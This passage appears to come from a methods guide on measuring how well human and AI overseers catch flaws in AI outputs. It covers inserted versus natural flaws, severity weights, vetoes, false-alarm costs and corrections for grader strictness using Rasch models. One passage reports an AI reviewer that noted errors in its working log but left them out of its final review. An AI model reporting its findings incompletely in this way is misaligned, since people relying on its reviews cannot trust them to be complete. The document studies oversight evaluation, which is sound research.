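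In a simpler and more revealing baseline, Xu and colleagues gave VeriPhy's main model the prompt and all the frames and asked it once for a list of flaws. It found 222 flaws with one call per clip, while VeriPhy found 228 with 14. VeriPhy's extra steps hardly improved recall, but they may still be worthwhile because they record the evidence for each finding.

VeriPhy made 871 findings, and 26% of them matched a recorded flaw. Its precision could be far higher than 26%, because only one person had annotated each clip and no expert judged whether the other 643 findings were correct. Every clip had at least one recorded flaw, so the experiment can't measure how often VeriPhy would report flaws in a clip that has none.

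Recall varied widely by type of flaw. The system found 84% of flaws in on-screen text but only 49% of wrong counts, partly because its counting tool could lose track of an object and then report it absent. In a separate test on 502 flaws, Xu and colleagues gave the planning model written lessons drawn from its earlier misses. Recall rose from 67.7% to 74.7%, but the planner also checked 1.76 times as many claims, and the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from asking better questions rather than checking more claims.

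### Inserted errors in research papers

Nguyen and colleagues used a five-stage procedure to put errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A program found passages that could hold an error, and an AI model wrote false versions of some of them. The program discarded edits that would break the document. A second AI model rejected edits that looked like typing mistakes or weren't errors, and the program inserted the rest. The full set has 3,365 errors in 74 papers.

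The reviewing systems returned comments, each with a quotation from the paper. A comment counted as a detection only if its quotation overlapped the altered text and an AI judge agreed that the comment explained the same error. The results below are for 24 of the papers. OpenAIReview reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, and Reviewer3 is a commercial system.

| Percentage of inserted errors caught | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, single prompt | Reviewer3 |
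|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or interpretation | 85.2 | 67.0 | 35.4 |
| False claims | 83.3 | 67.0 | 28.1 |
| Faulty reasoning in proofs | 70.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Small mathematical edits | 47.3 | 45.8 | 18.8 |
| All | 71.6 | 59.8 | 26.5 |

OpenAIReview beats the single prompt by 18 points on experimental errors but by only 1.5 on small mathematical edits, so the overall gap depends on how many errors of each type the researchers chose to insert. Separate results for each error type let a reader who mostly cares about algebra see that the extra software adds little there.

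Reviewer3's recall is low partly because it is meant to report only the most important problems, usually in 5 to 10 comments, while the procedure produced a median of 46 errors per paper. A review of that length can't cover most of them. A human reviewer with an hour would have the same difficulty, so experiments with people should use documents with only a few inserted errors each.

Nguyen and colleagues could not measure precision, because a comment on an unaltered passage might describe a real error that was already in the paper. They did release a public version of OpenAIReview, where users voted down 283 comments. An AI model classed 38.5% of these as false, 17.3% as trivial, and 22.3% as correct points that the user had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these figures give some idea of what annoys users but don't measure precision.

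### Errors in the list and in the matching

A false entry on the defect list lowers the score of every overseer who correctly doesn't report it. One researcher on Nguyen's team checked 40 of the inserted errors and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. If that sample is typical, a perfect reviewer who ignored the invalid entries would score between 82.5% and 95%, so the best system's 71.6% is closer to the highest achievable score than a comparison with 100% suggests.

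False entries mattered even more in Mahmud's study of chip-code reviewers. Six of the original 120 "buggy" designs were logically correct and failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. These six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers apparently missed, and Mahmud removed them from the main results.

The judge that matches claims to defects makes mistakes too. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted contradictions into 257 AI papers and used OpenAI's o3 to decide whether a review had caught them. On unaltered papers, o3 correctly answered no 99.9% of the time. On a set of reviews that had caught the contradiction, it recognised only 86.8% of the catches. A judge like this understates recall by about 13%, so a system that caught 60% of defects would appear to catch 52%. The systems' ranking would stay the same as long as the judge was equally likely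 to overlook a catch by any of them. A system that describes problems unusually could have more of its catches overlooked, so it is worth having a person check some of each system's apparent misses.

A reviewer that appears to miss an error may have noticed it but not reported it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one inserted error each, and the best reviewer caught 27% of the errors. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review. The low score was fair, since an author would have seen only the review, but failing to report an error needs a different remedy from failing to notice it.

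### Inserted flaws and natural ones

The main objection to inserted flaws is that AI systems may make different mistakes on their own. McAleese and colleagues compared their inserted bugs with natural ones that a human rater had already pointed out in ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. The natural bugs were not a fair sample either, because they excluded errors that nobody had noticed, which are the most worrying kind for oversight.

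Mahmud got the opposite result using natural bugs found through simulation rather than by a reviewer. On the same 42 designs, twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). The results probably differ because Mahmud's inserted bugs changed a single operator, which a reviewer may find easy to see, while McAleese and colleagues' contractors were trying to fool a critic. Inserted flaws can therefore be either harder or easier to catch than natural ones, so recall on them is a poor estimate of how many errors an overseer would catch in practice.

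More seriously, the comparison between overseers can also change when the flaws are natural rather than inserted. The version of CriticGPT without the search over candidate critiques was better than ChatGPT at naming inserted bugs, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. The evidence for a reversal is limited, because the researchers used a different measure for each set of bugs and ChatGPT had much more training. A version of ChatGPT with similar training did worse than CriticGPT on both sets. Still, an overseer who practises on inserted flaws may learn to find only those kinds of flaws.

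Making each flaw look natural doesn't solve this. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work and found their errors more plausible than real students' errors. But 46% of the AI's errors were faulty conditions and another 22% were mistakes at boundaries, while the students' errors were much more varied. A collection can therefore be unrepresentative even if every program in it could pass as a student's. In Teo and colleagues' audit of 50 inserted contradictions, raters thought only 8% sounded obviously AI-written but 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences, so an attentive reader could notice the poor fit before understanding the error.

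Flaws written by AI could also favour AI overseers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that wrote and filtered their errors may miss the same kinds of errors as the models under test, so the errors in the test may be easy for AI reviewers to notice. An experiment comparing people with AI systems should therefore have both people and several models write the flaws.

Researchers often insert flaws because natural ones are hard to collect. *Tricky²* (2026), which adds AI-written bugs to programs that already contain human ones, calls natural AI faults more realistic but infeasible to collect at scale. That seems right for most work, but a small set of natural errors can still serve as a check. Tests can expose natural errors in code, as they did for Mahmud, and experts with the original data and several days can find them in a report like the hospital's. With 50 natural errors, the 95%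 interval for an overseer's recall extends up to about 14 points either side. That is too wide to separate two similar overseers, but it would reveal one who catches 80% of inserted flaws and only half of the natural ones.

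## Weighting errors by how much harm they do

Suppose the hospital report has one critical flaw, its claim that reminders will work nationwide, and four minor ones, such as a mislabelled chart. Priya finds only the four minor flaws, and Jonas finds only the critical one. Recall counts every flaw equally, so Priya scores 4/5 and Jonas 1/5, though most hospitals would prefer Jonas's review.

The obvious remedy is to count the critical flaw as $w$ minor ones:

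$$\text{Priya}=\frac{4}{4+w},\qquad \text{Jonas}=\frac{w}{4+w}$$

Priya and Jonas tie at $w=4$. At $w=25$, Priya scores 0.14 and Jonas scores 0.86. Who scores higher depends on the weight, so the experimenter needs a reason for choosing it.

### Adding up penalties

The best-known weights come from translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework in which evaluators mark each error in a translation, label its severity and add up the penalties. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the default weights:

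| Severity | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Seriously affects understanding, reliability or use | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | 25 |

The basic score is 100 minus the penalty points per hundred words. Lommel and colleagues let users change the weights. *LQM* (2026), a newer translation scheme, keeps 1, 5 and 25, but the European Union Directorate-General for Translation's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) uses 50, 150 and 1,500, which makes a critical error worth 30 minor ones.

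Nobody seems to have derived these weights from measured harm. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. They chose 5 because it best balanced ranking translation systems stably with telling them apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) also used stability to choose among four sets of weights, and settled on 1, 5 and 10. Stability is useful in a score, but it isn't evidence that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one.

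Adding penalties also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of errors. One large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that it doesn't. Its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation, but a seven-page sample for three or four, not seven. Under the default weights, 25 mislabelled charts also count as much as one recommendation that could hurt somebody, which few people would accept.

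### Letting one critical miss fail the overseer

A veto rule avoids that trade. Many schemes for grading translations fail a text for a single critical error. For overseers, the rule could give zero to anyone who misses a critical flaw and ordinary recall to everyone else. Priya would then score 0 and Jonas 0.2.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) scored AI models on 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an offer to buy a company. Each task has mandatory criteria based on the mistakes an expert would expect. Failing any of them acts as a veto and gives a score of zero. One such mistake is drafting a performance plan for an employee without noticing that the employee is a protected whistleblower. An additive score could still give such a plan a respectable mark if it were well written. The best of 16 models passed only 27.9% of tasks, yet the answers that scored zero met about half of the other criteria.

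*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which is about training models on rubric scores, points out that a model can offset a deduction, but not a veto, by adding material that earns points. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking an additive score by calculating how much of it remains if the essential requirement fails completely and everything else succeeds. Priya's result fits this case. She keeps 14% at a weight of 25, but 44% at a weight of 5. She would also keep 44% at a weight of 25 if the report had 20 minor flaws and she found them all.

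Vetoes have a problem, which is that one wrong label can decide the whole score. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a score of 0 out of 3 on any dimension rejects the whole report, so the researchers told a second set of reviewers to raise a 0 to a 1 if the expert's written reasons described work that deserved a 1. An oversight experiment with a veto needs a similar check on every critical label. A veto also discards information, since an overseer who misses one critical flaw out of ten gets the same zero as one who misses all ten.

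### Recall for each class of flaw

The experimenter can avoid choosing a weight by reporting recall on critical and minor flaws separately. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) and *CR-Bench* (2026) did this for AI code reviewers, and both found higher recall on serious defects than on trivial ones. Plain recall would therefore understate how well these reviewers catch serious defects if most of the listed defects were trivial.

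*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with those of five automated systems. An AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, pooled the flaws from all the reviews of a paper, merged duplicates and checked each flaw against the paper without knowing who had raised it. It labelled a flaw critical if fixing it would take new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims, and minor if editing the text would be enough. It was told to label borderline flaws critical if fixing them could plausibly alter the main conclusions.

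This rule measures the difficulty of fixing a flaw at least as much as the harm it does. The wrong missed-appointment rate in the hospital report takes a few seconds to correct, so it might well count as minor, even if the hospital was about to base its budget on that figure.

| | Critical recall | Minor recall | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 0.311 | 0.253 | 0.975 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.470 | 0.972 |
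| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.231 | 0.967 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.316 | 0.977 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.969 |
| SEA | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.984 |

Reviewer2 leads in both classes, so it would come first whatever the weight. Pooling explains part of its lead, because every valid flaw that only Reviewer2 raises counts as a miss for all the others. But the grader judged only about 3.6% of its flaws invalid, against 16.2% for CycleReviewer, so it isn't just listing complaints at random. Both figures are probably too low, since the grader was biased toward accepting flaws.

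TreeReview found more of the minor flaws than the human reviews did, but fewer of the critical ones. If papers have five minor flaws for every critical one, TreeReview has better recall when all flaws count equally, but the human reviews have better recall once a critical flaw counts for more than about 4.8 minor ones. Phan and colleagues note that about a quarter of TreeReview's arguments were about clarity and formatting.

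They also repeated the analysis on 150 papers with other graders. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the grader, TreeReview again did better than the human reviews on minor flaws and worse on critical ones. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the human reviews did better on both.

### Putting the critical flaws first

The last column of the table scores the order in which a review raises its flaws, which matters to a reader who may stop halfway. The formula is

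$$\text{order score}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\log_2(p_i+1)}$$

where $p_i$ is the position of valid flaw $i$ in the review, $w_i$ is 2 for a critical flaw and 1 for a minor one, and $B$ is the sum for the best possible order. A review that raises a minor flaw, a critical one, another minor one and another critical one has a sum of 3.62. Putting both critical flaws first would give 4.19, so the score is 0.86.

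All the reviewers scored between 0.967 and 0.984, and Phan and colleagues draw no conclusions from the ranking. They take the scores to mean that everyone puts critical flaws first. That may be true, but even the worst order of those four flaws, with both minor ones first, scores 0.83. With a critical weight of 25 instead of 2, that order would score 0.60, so a larger weight would make the measure more informative.

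The order score also ignores the flaws that a review leaves out, so it is useful only alongside recall. A review that raised only minor flaws would score a perfect 1, and SEA has the best order score but the lowest critical recall.

### A price for false alarms

An overseer who calls everything a critical flaw will never miss one. Weighted recall, vetoes and recall by class all reward this, so the experimenter needs to charge for false alarms as well. The simplest way is to add up costs:

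$$\text{cost}=\sum_{\text{missed flaws}} w_i+c\times\text{false alarms}$$

With a critical weight of 25, Priya's misses carry a penalty of 25 and Jonas's a penalty of 4. If Jonas also made six false claims, each with penalty $c$, his total would be $4+6c$. He would then do worse than Priya if each false claim counted for more than 3.5 minor flaws. That penalty seems high if someone can dismiss a false claim in a minute, but not if an analyst has to spend a day rechecking the raw data for each one.

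Mahmud considers false rejection the failure most likely to make an AI code reviewer unusable. How much harm it does in practice depends on how common bad work is. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates that if 10% of programs were defective, 34.7% of the rejections under its fullest prompt would be of correct code. If 30% were defective, only 12.1% would be, even though the reviewers are equally good in both cases. A calculation of expected harm therefore has to use the rate of flaws that overseers will meet in real work, which may be far from the rate in the experiment.

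### Experts disagree about what is critical

Every scheme so far takes the severity labels as given, but experts often disagree about them. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical class because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. Lommel and colleagues think some disagreement is unavoidable, since even well-qualified linguists differ on how severe a translation error is.

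Phan and colleagues had 20 experienced researchers relabel flaws from 30 papers. The researchers' agreement with the AI grader on severity was low (kappa = 0.347). The paper also reports 100% agreement to within one level, but the scale has only two levels, so any two ratings would agree to within one.

The grader's mistakes in labelling severity had surprisingly little effect on the comparison between systems. When Phan and colleagues replaced the grader's severity labels with the experts', only systems that were already statistically tied changed places. For every system, the grader labelled some borderline cases too severely and others too leniently, so its mistakes mostly didn't favour any system. Scoring with a veto is more vulnerable to such mistakes, because changing one label can turn a good score into zero.

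Experts should label the severity of each flaw before any overseer sees the outputs, so that knowing who found which flaw can't influence the labels. If overseers find flaws that aren't on the list, experts should label those without knowing who found them. If two experts disagree about a flaw's severity, the experimenter can calculate the scores under both labels and see whether the result changes.

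### Few critical flaws, noisy scores

A large weight makes the score depend on a small number of flaws. Suppose a set of reports contains $N_C$ critical flaws and $N_M$ minor ones, and an overseer finds each flaw with probability $p$, independently of the others. The standard error of weighted recall is

$$SE=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\times\frac{\sqrt{w^2N_C+N_M}}{wN_C+N_M}$$

With 80 minor flaws and a 60% chance of finding each flaw of either kind, the standard errors in percentage points are:

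| Weight on a critical flaw | 5 critical flaws | 20 critical flaws | 80 critical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 5.3 |

If five of the 85 flaws are critical and each has a weight of 25, finding or missing one of them moves the score by 12 points. The 85 flaws then carry about as much information as 13 equally weighted ones. If two overseers' successes were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores would extend more than 35 points either side, so the experiment could detect only very large differences. In practice, flaws in the same report are also not independent, which usually reduces precision further.

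Reporting recall separately for critical and minor errors shows which figure is noisier, though it doesn't reduce the noise. In the same example, the standard error is 22 points for critical recall and 5.5 for minor recall, so readers will know to put little weight on the critical figure.

The solution is to test on more outputs that contain critical flaws. With 80 of them, a weight of 25 gives the same standard error as equal weights did with five. If natural critical flaws are too rare, the experimenter can insert some. But the test set should still include outputs without critical flaws, to measure false alarms. The experimenter should also calculate expected harm using the natural rate of critical flaws, not the inflated rate in the test set.

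### Fixing the weights in advance

Someone who has already seen the results can usually find a defensible weight that favours the protocol they prefer. In the translation schemes above, a critical error counts for between 10 and 30 minor ones. Jonas beats Priya throughout that range, but he would lose at the weight of 2 that PRISM uses in its order score. If the report had 20 minor flaws and Priya found all of them, she would win at a weight of 10 and lose at 25.

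The experimenter should therefore write down the weights before testing anyone, preferably using answers from the people who will rely on the work. Lommel and colleagues suggest asking how many minor errors a reader would accept in 1,000 words, and how many major ones. Someone who would accept ten minor errors or two major ones is in effect weighting a major error five times as heavily as a minor one. The hospital could answer a similar question about reports, but it might accept no critical flaws at all, which would be an argument for a veto.

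It is still worth showing the results over a range of weights. For two overseers, J and P, the scores cross at

$$w^*=\frac{M_P-M_J}{C_J-C_P}$$

where $M$ and $C$ are the numbers of minor and critical flaws that each one found. For Jonas and Priya this is $(4-0)/(1-0)=4$. If one overseer found more of both kinds, the formula gives a negative number and no positive weight can change the order. If the crossing point falls within the range that reasonable people use, the experimenter should say that the comparison depends on the weight and report where it changes. The counts are themselves uncertain, so a crossing point based on a difference of one or two critical flaws could easily move a long way in a second experiment.

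## Detecting and correcting differences between graders

Every expert reference depends on graders, and graders can differ in consistent ways. Exam boards have studied these differences for decades so that candidates don't fail because of who marked their exam. Their methods also work for oversight experiments, where a strict grader can make a good report look bad.

Agreement rates alone won't show which graders are too strict or too lenient. Thomas Eckes's chapter in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) analyses a German exam in which 18 trained graders marked 307 essays on a four-level scale. Graders 13 and 16 gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they both marked, a higher rate than almost any other pair. They were also the two strictest graders, so they agreed partly because both marked too low. Grader 13 agreed with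 Grader 03 on only 5 of 21 essays, and Grader 03 gave the higher level to the other 16. They ranked the essays fairly similarly and differed mainly in strictness.

### Four grader effects and their signs

| Effect | What the grader does | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Gives lower grades than others do to the same work | A lower average on shared outputs |
| Halo | Lets one impression colour the grades on every criterion | Nearly equal grades for, say, accuracy and clarity, where other graders see a difference |
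| Central tendency | Avoids the ends of the scale | Mostly 3s on outputs that other graders give 1s and 5s |
| Drift | Becomes stricter or more lenient over time | A different average when the same outputs come round again |

*Rater effects*, an editorial on this research, says experts generally consider strictness the most widespread and harmful effect. Halo is harder to establish because a report may really be equally good in every respect. *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* calls this true halo, and calls it illusory halo when it comes from the grader. If several graders mark the same reports and only one gives each report similar scores on every criterion, the halo is more likely to come from that grader than from the reports.

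### When raw averages point the wrong way

Suppose overseers correct eight reports, four unaided and four with an AI critic. Ines grades the unaided four 2, 3, 3 and 4. Hugo grades the other four 3, 4, 4 and 5. The averages are 3.0 and 4.0, so the critic seems to improve the reports by a full grade.

Ines and Hugo also grade the same two extra reports. Ines gives them 2 and 3, while Hugo gives them 4 and 5, so Hugo appears to be two grades more generous. If we add one to each of Ines's grades and subtract one from each of Hugo's, their averages become 4.0 and 3.0, and the critic seems to make the reports worse.

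Two shared reports are far too few to settle this. If the gap between the graders varies from report to report with a standard deviation of one grade, the 95% interval for the average gap is ±1.4 grades, so the critic's apparent effect of −1 could easily be zero. With 20 shared reports, the interval would shrink to ±0.4 grades. If the graders shared no reports, we couldn't tell whether Hugo grades generously or was given better reports.

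### The many-facet Rasch model

With many graders and several criteria, it is easier to estimate all the differences at once. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade } c+1)}{P(\text{grade } c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

The left-hand side is the log odds that a grader gives the higher of two neighbouring grades. It depends on four things:

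- $\theta_i$ is the quality of output $i$.
- $\rho_r$ is the strictness of grader $r$.
- $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of criterion $d$. High grades for evidence may be harder to get than high grades for clarity.
- $\tau_c$ is the step threshold between grades $c$ and $c+1$. Moving from 4 to 5 usually takes better work than moving from 2 to 3.

For example, an output might have a quality of 1, with the criterion difficulty and the threshold between 3 and 4 both set to zero. A grader with an average strictness of zero then has log odds of 1 and chooses 4 over 3 about 73% of the time. A grader with a strictness of 2 has log odds of $1-2=-1$ and chooses 4 over 3 about 27% of the time.

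Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed grades most likely. The fitted model also gives each output a fair average, the grade we would expect from a grader of average strictness. In the German exam, the spread in strictness between graders was about a third as large as the spread in ability between candidates. One candidate was graded by a strict pair, Graders 13 and 16, and averaged 4.33 on a scale from 2 to 5. The candidate's fair average was 4.84, high enough for the top level. Using fair averages would have changed the level of 53 candidates, or about one in six.

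The model can also identify erratic graders. It predicts each grade and divides the grader's squared errors by the amount expected from chance, so a typical grader scores about 1. A common rule of thumb is to investigate graders who score above 1.5, whose grades are less predictable than expected, and those who score below 0.5, whose grades are suspiciously uniform. Halo and central tendency can both produce uniform grades.

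### Linking graders through shared outputs

The model can compare two graders only if shared outputs connect them, either directly or through other graders. For example, it can compare two graders who marked none of the same outputs if each shares outputs with a third grader.

Even when every output has two graders, some graders may not be connected to the others through shared outputs. If Graders 1 and 2 mark the first five reports and Graders 3 and 4 mark the other five, the two pairs have no reports in common. In the German exam, each essay had two graders, but 17 of the 18 graders formed three unconnected groups. The eighteenth connected them by marking two essays from each of the others' piles, which took only 34 extra markings.

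In an oversight experiment, it is safer to have every grader mark the same 20 or so outputs, covering the full range of quality and mixed in with the rest. Repeating some of them near the end can reveal whether a grader's standards have drifted. But shared outputs show only how strict graders are relative to one another. To detect whether the whole panel is lenient, the experimenter also needs some outputs with trusted grades from outside the panel.

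### What correction can change

Correcting for graders' strictness can change which AI system ranks first. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed grades that 15 people had given to summaries of news articles. T5 had the highest raw average of any AI system. After correction, two systems trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Strict graders had marked one of these two systems, and one of those graders also kept to the middle of the scale.

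The new ranking isn't necessarily right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each system, so the zero points may not be quite comparable, and no independent standard shows which order is correct. They present the analysis as a proof of concept.

Correcting each grader by a single number may also be too simple. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person. But on the questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide, they generally did so less readily than their overall tendencies predicted. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from the prediction. A single correction for each model would therefore have made some answers worse.

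The same study found that the thresholds between the five answer options were out of order on those three questions, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more hateful comment. Agreement statistics didn't reveal this fault, because the models still agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 on the violence question). Merging some of the options might fix such a scale.

The basic model also assumes that every grader is equally consistent and that each grader's strictness stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. It allows a grade to depend on the output the grader saw just before, and allows a grader to become better or worse at telling good work from bad during a session. Most oversight experiments probably have too few grades to estimate these effects well. An easy alternative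 is to give each grader the outputs in a different random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same outputs.

### An audit of twelve model graders

AI models are cheap enough that each can grade every output several times. Sunkavalli (2026) did this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit of twelve models with over 100,000 scoring calls. In the main test, each model graded 977 essays three times. The essays were practice for Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1000.

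The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human grades, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below, a span of 219 points. Their correlations with the human grades were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve models fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a grader by correlation would not have seen the difference in strictness. On four sets of English essays, the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

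All five version changes in the study shifted strictness by more than chance would explain, but not in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The English essays had only eleven graders because one model became unavailable partway through. These models are no longer the newest, but the results show that an offset measured on one version may be badly wrong for the next.

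An experimenter should record the exact version of any model grader and regrade a fixed set of outputs whenever that version changes. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of five shifts in grading at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

Comparing a model's grades with human grades on a few essays also makes it possible to correct the model's grades. Without correction, the models' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each model's average offset reduced this to 167 points when Sunkavalli estimated the offset from 10 essays, and to 160 with 100. Ten essays therefore gave most of the improvement that 100 did, but the remaining error was large. Some of it probably comes from the human grades, which were taken from essay-correction websites with no record of who graded each essay.

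In the audit, correcting for strictness did not reliably change which models agreed best with people, though the test could have detected only large changes. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays and criteria, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human graders. An earlier comparison in the audit had suggested that models showed more halo than trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo, so it is a sensible precaution whether or not models show more halo than people.

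### How many graders are enough

Generalizability theory divides the variance in grades by cause. Some comes from differences in the outputs' quality, and some from differences in the graders' strictness. Some comes from interactions, where a grader favours particular outputs more than other graders do. The rest is error, such as a model giving the same essay a different grade on another attempt.

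For the Brazilian essays, counting differences between essay questions as part of the outputs, the audit's figures are:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs ($V_o$) | 14,552 | 60.1% |
| Graders ($V_g$) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Interaction ($V_{og}$) | 3,716 | 15.4% |
| Error ($V_e$) | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the outputs. If $n$ different graders mark each output and we average their grades, the unwanted parts shrink by a factor of $n$:

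$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_o}{V_o+(V_g+V_{og}+V_e)/n}$$

For two graders this is $14{,}552/(14{,}552+9{,}641/2)=0.75$, and for four it is 0.86. If the same graders mark every output, their strictness affects all outputs alike, so we can leave out $V_g$ when only the order of the outputs matters.

| Graders per output | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the grades themselves | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
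| Reliability of the order | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

An experimenter who can collect four grades per output should get them from four different graders, which is much more useful than asking one model four times. Repeating the same model reduces only the error term, so the reliability of the grades rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

These figures are specific to the models and essays in the audit, so a new experiment needs a pilot in which several graders mark the same outputs and mark some of them twice. The pilot should come before any overseers are tested, because an unreliable reference limits how well even a perfect overseer can agree with it.

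A reliable panel can still be wrong. The twelve models' average grade for the Brazilian essays was about 88 points below the human reference. Adding more models of the same kind would make the average steadier without bringing it closer to the human grades.

### Cases that people and models find hard

Graders' strictness and the quality of the outputs don't explain every disagreement. Cong and colleagues used the Rasch model to look for outputs that remain hard to grade after accounting for both. Eight people and 17 small open AI models had graded 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately to the people's grades and the AI models' grades, then measured how far the actual grades were from the predicted ones.

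The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.372, and their hard cases overlapped even less, with a correlation of 0.145. The weak models and untrained people on the panels don't fully explain this. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hard cases.

Grades for factual consistency (whether the source article supports the summary) were unusually hard for the AI models to predict. By the researchers' definition, 75% of these grades were hard cases for the models and 51% were hard cases for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. If stronger models show the same pattern, an experimenter with a limited budget should have human graders spend more time checking facts than judging style. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the pattern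 needs testing on current models.

### Correcting Overseer A

In the ten-output example, Overseer A looks like a generous grader. A's grades match the experts' on only two reports, but subtracting one grade from each gives eight matches:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Overseer A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
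| Overseer A minus 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Overseer B matches the experts on six reports, so the correction moves A from well behind B to ahead of it. The correction can't help B, because B's grades already have the same average as the experts' grades.

The correction fails on outputs 9 and 10 because A had reached the top of the scale. A may have thought them better than outputs 7 and 8 but had no higher grade to give, or may not have noticed any difference. Either way, all four got the same grade, so no later calculation can separate them. The ceiling also makes A look less generous. A's grades are on average 0.8 above the experts', but exactly 1 above on the eight outputs where A could grade higher than the experts did.

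The Rasch model partly accounts for ceilings, because the same difference in strictness changes the expected grade less near the ends of the scale. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, making a grader one unit more lenient raises the expected grade of a middling output from 3.0 to 3.9. For an output two units better, it raises the expected grade only from 4.5 to 4.8. But if A's grades are the only evidence, the model still estimates the same quality for four reports with the same grade.

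Experimenters have to address an excess of top grades before or during grading. If a pilot shows that overseers give too many, the experimenter can add grades above the current maximum and describe what work would deserve them. Overseers can also compare the outputs they gave the top grade.

Even without a ceiling, a constant correction may not fit every output. Sunkavalli's models were stricter with good essays than with weak ones on two of the four sets of English essays, but showed no such pattern on the third set and the reverse on the fourth. As a first check, plotting the gap between overseer and experts against the experts' grades can help show whether the gap changes with quality, but random errors in those grades can create a false slope. Sunkavalli avoided this by sorting the essays by one person's grades and measuring the gap from another person's.

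### When leniency is part of the failure

Differences in strictness between graders are a nuisance, and the experimenter should correct them whenever the data allow it. An overseer's leniency, however, may be one of the things the experiment is meant to measure.

Whether to correct A's grades before scoring depends on how people will use them. If they will use the grades only to pick the better of two reports on the same subject, it does no harm that A grades every report too high by the same amount, except when two reports of different quality both get the top grade. If the hospital will act on any report with a 4, A's generosity means it will act on three reports that the experts gave only a 3. Correcting A's grades before scoring would then hide a failure that matters to the hospital.

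A correction is fair if the hospital could make it too. The hospital would need experts to grade a sample of reports occasionally, so that it could compare their grades with A's and adjust for the difference. The experiment should imitate this by estimating the correction on one set of outputs and scoring the overseer on another. The eight matches above come from the same ten reports that revealed A's generosity, so that score is probably too high. Researchers should report scores both with and without correction, since the difference shows how much the hospital would gain from the extra work.

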